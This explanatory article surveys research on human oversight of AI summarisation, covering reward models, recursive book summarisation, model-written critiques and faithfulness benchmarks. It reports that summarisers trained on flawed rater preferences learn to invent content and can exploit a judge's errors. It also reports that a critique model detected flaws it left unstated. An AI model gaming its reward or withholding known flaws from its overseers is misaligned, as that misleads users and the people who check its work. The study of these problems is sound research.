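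The link between benchmark scores and results was much weaker for reinforcement learning. The researchers trained the same language model with PPO against 17 reward models. Poor reward models gave poor results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced models of similar quality. Some high-scoring reward models did badly because they were built from a different model than the one being trained, such as another fine-tuned version of the same Llama base model, or were trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers using reinforcement learning to build a reward model from their own model, following the recipe of a high-scoring one, instead of using the finished reward model.

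## Summaries of texts too long for the rater to read

The 2020 raters read each Reddit post before comparing two summaries of it, which was easy because no post was longer than 512 tokens. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) found in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* that their raters needed over 12 hours on average to read a book. A rater who hasn't read the book can judge whether a summary is clear and coherent, but not whether it invents a scene or leaves out the ending.

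A reward model fitted to such comparisons learns to score what the raters could see. Suppose two summaries of a novel are identical except that one adds a vivid scene that isn't in the book. Raters who notice the invention prefer the faithful summary 90% of the time. Raters who don't notice prefer the faithful summary only 40% of the time, because the other one seems to cover more. The last column shows the score difference that best fits their choices under the Bradley–Terry model.

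| Raters who notice the invention | Choices for the faithful summary | Faithful summary's lead in score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 45% | 62.5% | 0.51 |
| 27% | 53.5% | 0.14 |
| 10% | 45% | −0.20 |

If fewer than one rater in five notices that a summary contains an invented scene, the reward model scores it higher than the summary without one, and a summariser trained on that score will invent more scenes. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because the raters' mistakes all favour the same summary.

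Raters can accept a summary that contains errors even when they have the source at hand. *Averaging Bias* compares people's verdicts on whole summaries with language models' verdicts on each sentence. Under the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful, so people's verdicts should follow the worst sentence. On two of four benchmarks, they followed the average sentence more closely, whichever of five models judged the sentences. On the other two, the result depended on the model. In a ten-sentence summary, one invented sentence lowers the average only from 1 to 0.9, so raters are probably more likely to accept errors in longer summaries.

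### Splitting the book

Wu and colleagues, at OpenAI, divided the work into pieces short enough for a rater to read. A simple program split each book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens. The summariser, a version of GPT-3, condensed each passage to at most 128 tokens. The program then joined 10 to 13 of these summaries into a new text for the summariser to condense. Two more rounds of joining and condensing usually produced a summary of the whole book. At each step the summariser also received as many earlier summaries from the same level as would fit, to provide context.

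Every step is an ordinary summarisation task, so the researchers could follow the 2020 procedure closely. Raters wrote summaries for the model to imitate, then compared pairs of the model's own summaries. The reward model learned from comparisons at all levels. Reading a passage took a rater about 2.5 minutes, and each comparison took another 1.5. Training began with the opening passages of books and moved to higher levels only when the lower summaries looked reasonable, because raters can't usefully compare summaries of nonsense. Each step had its own reward, which was not passed to other levels.

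Under a new rule, the raters also had to treat each summary's length as its budget and choose the summary that used its budget better. Wu and colleagues report that length then had an insignificant effect on quality, so they did not need to correct for it.

The project also tested whether comparisons beat carefully written examples, a question the 2020 experiment had left open. On opening passages, a model trained on 10,000 written summaries and 10,000 comparisons clearly outperformed one trained to imitate 20,000 written summaries. The same trained raters produced both kinds of data, and a comparison took them about a third as long as writing a summary.

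To test summaries of whole books, the researchers chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which were too recent to be in the model's training data. Two raters read each book, wrote their own summaries, and then scored the models' summaries and each other's. They agreed nearly 80% of the time on which of two model-written summaries was better. The best model scored 6 out of 7 on just over 5% of its summaries and 5 on just over 15%, but its average was far below that of the human summaries. The summariser could read only 2,048 tokens at once, so these scores are now dated and less instructive than how the errors arose.

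### How errors pass between levels

Whole-book summaries scored lower than the summaries at any single step. Raters had judged each step's summary only against the text it was made from, which consisted of other summaries at every level above the lowest.

A summariser given one passage of *Pride and Prejudice* wrote that someone proposed marriage to the main character, because the passage describes a request for the character's hand. The rest of the chapter, which the summariser did not have, makes clear that the request was for a dance. Under the project's rules, a summary at the next level that repeats the proposal is faithful to its input, and one that corrected it to a dance would count as inaccurate. The reward at higher levels therefore favours repeating mistakes from lower levels over correcting them.

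Mistakes also build up from one step to the next, even when each rater sees few of them. If 95% of the statements at each of four steps are faithful to their input, and later steps correct nothing, only 81% of the statements in the final summary are faithful to the book.

Summarising a book passage by passage also hurts coverage. In a mystery, the summary of a passage may omit a clue that looks trivial until the last chapter. Resentment that builds through dozens of small details may not appear in any passage's summary, even though it is a main theme of the book. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* did not mention his presidency. Raters also complained that the model mixed up characters and listed events without connecting them.

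More training at the higher levels didn't noticeably improve summaries of whole books. Models trained only on the first group of passages and the summary that joins them did about as well as models trained on every level. Wu and colleagues couldn't fully explain this. One likely cause is that raters agreed less often when the summaries they worked from were less coherent, which made the comparisons at those levels noisier.

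The researchers would have preferred raters to judge each summary against the book itself, using the lower-level summaries as a guide to it. A rater could then catch the marriage proposal. The researchers didn't try this, partly because their models could process so little text at once.

### Pointing out flaws to the rater

Another response is to leave the source whole and tell the rater where to look. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to write critiques, short statements that each describe one flaw in a summary. Each summary answered a question about a passage, for example what happened to a girl called Yafa in the winter of 1990.

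Raters listed every flaw they could find in a summary, either alone or with the help of eight critiques from the model. Some summaries were written by the model, some by people, and some by people who deliberately planted a flaw that would be hard to spot. For example, in the passage about Yafa, soldiers take her father away, but in the misleading summary they take her mother.

Raters found about 50% more flaws with the critiques, in roughly the same time. The first three rows of the table cover the misleading summaries, whose writers knew the planted flaw and checked what the raters had found. The last two rows cover the model's summaries.

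| Measure | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid flaws listed per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of listed flaws that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Model's summaries in which raters found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of the model's summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |

The planted flaws are the best evidence here. Raters listed more flaws, and the share that were valid barely fell, which suggests they weren't just believing whatever the model told them. Much of the increase came from minor flaws and missing information, with a smaller rise in inaccuracies. In the example of the invented scene, if 45% of raters noticed it instead of 27%, the faithful summary's lead would rise from 0.14 to 0.51.

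That calculation may be too hopeful. Saunders and colleagues first tested whether critiques helped people compare two summaries, the judgement a reward model usually learns from. They measured accuracy against the combined choices of five unassisted people. Critiques written by people helped, but the improvement from the model's critiques was within the noise. They also didn't train a summariser on the assisted judgements, so the experiment shows that raters found more flaws but doesn't show that a better reward model would result.

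The passages were also short enough to read, with at most 3,840 tokens, and the whole task took up to about ten minutes. Critiques might help more with a book, since there is more to miss. They would also be harder to check, because the rater would have to find the relevant page before deciding whether a critique is right.

### Flaws a model detects but does not state

Saunders and colleagues trained the same model to write critiques and to estimate the probability that a summary had any flaw. They could then check whether its critiques described the flaws reflected in its estimate.

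The model wrote two summaries in answer to the same question, and the researchers chose between them in two ways. In the first, they kept the summary with the lower estimated probability of a flaw. In the second, the model critiqued both summaries, a person judged whether each critique was valid and how serious the flaw was, and the researchers kept the summary with the less serious flaw. The first method chose better summaries, even though the second had a person's help. The gap stayed about the same from the smallest model to the largest.

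So the model had information about quality that its critiques left out. Some of the missing information may be harmless. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the estimate could rely on recognising the style of raters who tend to write poor summaries, which isn't a flaw anyone could point to. But if some of it concerns real errors, a rater who hasn't read the book has no other way to learn of them. A probability alone would help only if the rater trusted it without being able to check it.

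The experiment used models from 2022 that had learned only by imitation. Current models write much better critiques, but they also detect flaws better, so we can't infer from this whether the gap between the two abilities has closed.

### How faithful summaries of books are now

In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) hired people who had already read recent novels for pleasure, so that raters would not have to read the books for the study. Five language models summarised 26 books by splitting each book into parts and merging the summaries of those parts, and the readers checked 3,158 separate claims from the results. Even so, checking five summaries of one book took about 11 hours and cost $200.

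Readers found 91% of the claims in Claude 3 Opus's summaries faithful, compared with 78% for GPT-4 and 69% for Mixtral, an open model. At about 23 claims per summary, a 91% rate means the book doesn't fully support about two of them. Claude could take passages of up to 180,000 tokens, longer than most of the books, so it usually had few passage summaries to merge. Passage length can't be the whole reason for its lead, because GPT-4 Turbo, with passages of 100,000 tokens, did no better than GPT-4 with passages of about 2,000.

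Readers complained that all five models' summaries left out key events and themes. The two strongest models also gave too much space to the end of the book, whereas Wu and colleagues' raters had complained of too much attention to the beginning.

The 2025 study *VeriTrail* regenerated summaries of the same novels with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and 14% of the claims in its dataset lacked full support. The study keeps the summaries from every level so a checker can trace an error to the step that introduced it. For shorter sources, *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) reports that 79% to 87% of the content in a small Llama model's long summaries was faithful. This figure did not fall steadily as the context grew from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens.

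### How well language models check them

In 2024, language models were poor at checking summaries of novels, even though they could read a whole novel in moments. Half of the unfaithful claims in *FABLES* required indirect reasoning to refute, such as working out that a scene the summary describes as stirring up tension only shows one character protecting another. The best checker, Claude 3 Opus with the entire book, had an F1 score of 58.2 out of 100 on unfaithful claims. (F1 is high only if a checker catches most of the bad claims and raises few false alarms.) The model did worse when given only the quotations that readers had cited as evidence.

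More recent judges do better, though unevenly. *LongNovel* (2026) tests whether they can tell faithful from unfaithful summaries of novel excerpts of 16,000 to 100,000 tokens. Half of the summaries at each excerpt length contain errors, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Judge | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 78.5% | 81.0% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
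| GPT-5.2-chat | 78.5% | 77.0% | 81.0% | 74.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5% | 66.5% | 68.0% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 59.0% | 57.5% | 59.7% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on the benchmark's data | 77.5% | 79.5% | 75.0% | 72.0% |

*LongNovel* concludes that accuracy falls as the source gets longer, but DeepSeek's accuracy doesn't fall. Claude's decline is uncertain because the two longest settings have only 100 summaries each, and the 95% confidence interval for its 67% accuracy runs from 58% to 76%. Stronger models have appeared since the paper was written.

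Many of the errors are also artificial. Language models rewrote people's summaries to insert a wrong name, cause or event, and these changes may be easier or harder to spot than summarisers' own mistakes. A judge with 83% accuracy on a balanced test misses an error or wrongly flags a summary about one time in six, and a summariser trained with that judge as its reward can learn to exploit any pattern in those mistakes.

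### What became of the two responses

Splitting a text and merging the summaries of its parts is still common. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this map-reduce and recommends it for reducing invented content when summarising annual reports and long contracts. That advice needs some caution, since each merge can also pass an error into the next summary. *FABLES* and *VeriTrail* use splitting too, but only to write the summaries. People or models then check the result against the book, which is closer to the method Wu and colleagues had wanted than to the one they used.

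*FindTheFlaws* (2025) counts critiques among three main families of methods for supervising AI on work that people struggle to check, along with debate between models and games in which one model must convince another. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) asks people to judge a model's critiques as well as its answers. On one set of school mathematics questions, a small model answered 46% correctly. People who judged its answers were right 53% of the time, and people who judged critiques of its answers were right 56% of the time. But each exam question has one right answer, and it's not clear that the method would work for deciding what a summary of a novel should include.

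Showing raters the relevant evidence may help them more than showing them a verdict. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) reports that finding this evidence in the document is the slowest part of checking a summary. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of having a model do the searching. Their raters checked 1,918 sentences from chatbot answers against the web, not summaries against documents, but they also had to find evidence in more text than anyone could read.

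People working alone were right 75.1% of the time and the model 87.7%. People did better than the model on the 280 sentences where it was least confident. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the model raised accuracy to 89.3%, and showing the people the model's search results and quotations raised it to 91.3%. When people also saw the model's verdict and confidence, they relied on them too much. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also reports that it is hard to help people who can see the output of a system that is usually, but not always, right.

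For a long source, the equivalent would be to show the rater the pages that bear on each claim and let the rater judge it. This wouldn't reveal what the summary leaves out, because the pages are chosen to match claims the summary makes. The benefit may also fade. As Jain and colleagues' raters gained practice, even evidence alone stopped helping, and the displays that steered them towards an answer made them less accurate.
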